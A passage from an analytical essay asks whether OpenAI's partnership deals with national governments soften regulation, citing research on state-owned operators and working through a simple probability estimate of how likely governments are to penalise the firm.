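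Something similar may be happening with AI. Canadian ministers became interested in OpenAI's rules for reporting users to the police because many Canadians use ChatGPT and one of them was accused of murder. When more people use a firm's product, a government has more to lose by acting against the firm, but the product can also do more harm that the government needs to address. In the model, a deal can therefore raise B, the benefit of restraint, as well as S and D.

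State ownership has a less reassuring record. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how public and private operators complied with American laws on clean air and drinking water. The public ones broke the law more often and were less likely to be penalised when they did. Since governments owned those operators entirely, the finding applies poorly to a fund that owns less than 1% of OpenAI. It is more relevant to data centres that a state-backed company owns outright, such as G42's in Abu Dhabi, and suggests that inspections there are unlikely to be strict.

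### How much the record could be hiding

None of the six partner governments in the table appears to have fined OpenAI since signing its deal. That would be fairly likely even if the deals had no effect.

The six partnerships have lasted about seven years in total. Suppose a government without a deal has a 20% chance of imposing a serious penalty on OpenAI in any year, and that a deal either has no effect or halves this to 10%. Both rates are guesses. The chance of no penalty in seven years would be 21% (0.8^7) if deals had no effect and 48% (0.9^7) if they halved the risk.

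Someone who began with even odds on the two possibilities should then put the chance that deals make governments milder at about 70%. This estimate depends on the assumed 20% yearly rate of serious penalties without a deal. If that rate is 5%, the same record should raise the estimate only from 50% to about 55%. The lower rate may be more accurate, because national governments have seldom punished AI developers anywhere.

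The cases where partner governments did act should bring the estimate of the partnerships' effect back down. Britain dropped a copyright policy that AI firms wanted, South Korea brought its law into force on time, and Albanese attacked OpenAI in public. These actions would be unlikely if the partnerships had a large effect on every kind of decision. They are much weaker evidence about burdensome measures, such as a ban on releasing a new model until outsiders have tested it, because no partner government seems to have attempted one since signing.
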